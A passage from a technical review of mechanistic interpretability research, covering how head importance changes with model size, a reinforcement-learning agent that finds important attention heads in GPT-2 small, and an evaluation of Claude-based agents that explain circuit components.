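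Yin and Steinhardt provide the clearest evidence that a component's importance can change with model size. In their smallest model, with 70 million parameters, ablating induction heads harmed learning from examples about as much as ablating function-vector heads did. The difference widened as models grew. A researcher who studied only the small model would have found components that larger models also have, but would have misjudged which matters most in those models. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that strong versions of the idea that all models work alike are probably false.

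Studying a narrow task in a small model can reveal a kind of component that often exists in other models too. The component's importance carries over much less reliably, so researchers have to measure it again in each model.

### Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, working backwards from the logits. Algorithms can now do much of this search, and AI systems can attempt the interpretation. If automation reduced the work of task studies enough, it could change which method is the better use of a researcher's time.

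Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a small agent to find important heads in GPT-2 small by ablating them one at a time. For each head, the agent received the reward

$$r = (M - M') - (L' - L)$$

where $M$ is the logit difference on the task, $L$ is the loss on ordinary English text, and $M'$ and $L'$ are the same quantities without the head. A head earns a high reward if removing it hurts the task a lot and other text only a little. Training on two tasks, Mary-and-John and induction, took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. On a third task, completing Python docstrings, the agent could test five candidates at each step and keep the best. Its best find then averaged 2.10, close to the 2.18 available from trying every head and well above the 1.40 from random choices.

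On the Mary-and-John task, the agent's top ten heads included three of the four S-inhibition heads, but none of the name movers and neither of the negative name movers. The name movers are missing because backup heads compensate when only one is removed. When Khadka tested each head individually, name mover 9.6 ranked 138th out of 144.

The reward also discourages the agent from finding mechanisms like copy suppression. Suppose removing a head raises the logit difference by 0.3 and the loss on ordinary text by 0.01. The reward is −0.31, so the agent learns to avoid this head. The first term penalises heads that oppose the right answer, and the second penalises heads that are useful in other text. Khadka included the second deliberately, to separate task-specific heads from general-purpose ones. This suits a search for task-specific heads, but a search for general components would need nearly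 the opposite reward.

Speed also matters less here than it seems, because GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and a researcher can ablate each one. Knowing what to measure is harder, and automated methods can disagree badly. Li and Subramani found an overlap of only 0.23 between the circuits that two search methods produced for the same task.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, automated the work of explaining what each component of a known circuit does. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, proposed explanations, tested them with experiments it designed, and revised them, using about 14 tool calls per component. On six published circuit analyses, its explanations often matched those of the human researchers, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go did about as well.

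Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, and it listed most of the heads by number, along with their roles. The systems' agreement with the published paper might therefore reflect memory. To check, the team mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the experimental results. Accuracy fell sharply once the results were more than 70% noise, so the systems did depend on the evidence to some degree. At lower noise levels accuracy hardly changed, which could be due either to memory or to a pattern still visible in the data.

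Some of the disagreements came from errors in the published labels. One study had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head because of its role in the Mary-and-John circuit. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An automated check like this takes little compute and tests whether a head behaves the same way outside the task in which it was studied.

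Haklay and colleagues also proposed a way to judge explanations without human labels. If two heads have the same function, swapping their QK or OV circuits should barely change the model's output. They used this test to measure how cohesive groups of heads are, on a scale from −1 to 1. The groups in the published studies scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groupings therefore reflect some real similarity in function, although heads with the same label are far from interchangeable.

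The agent wrote new prompts to test whether a head's behaviour depended on the original template, for instance by replacing two people with a company and its client. Most task studies leave this step until later. The agent still had to describe the head's role in the task, and wider testing did not raise its score. Future systems could routinely run the same components on ordinary text. They could also record every task they try, including those that reveal no general mechanism, which would provide the success rate that is missing for human studies.
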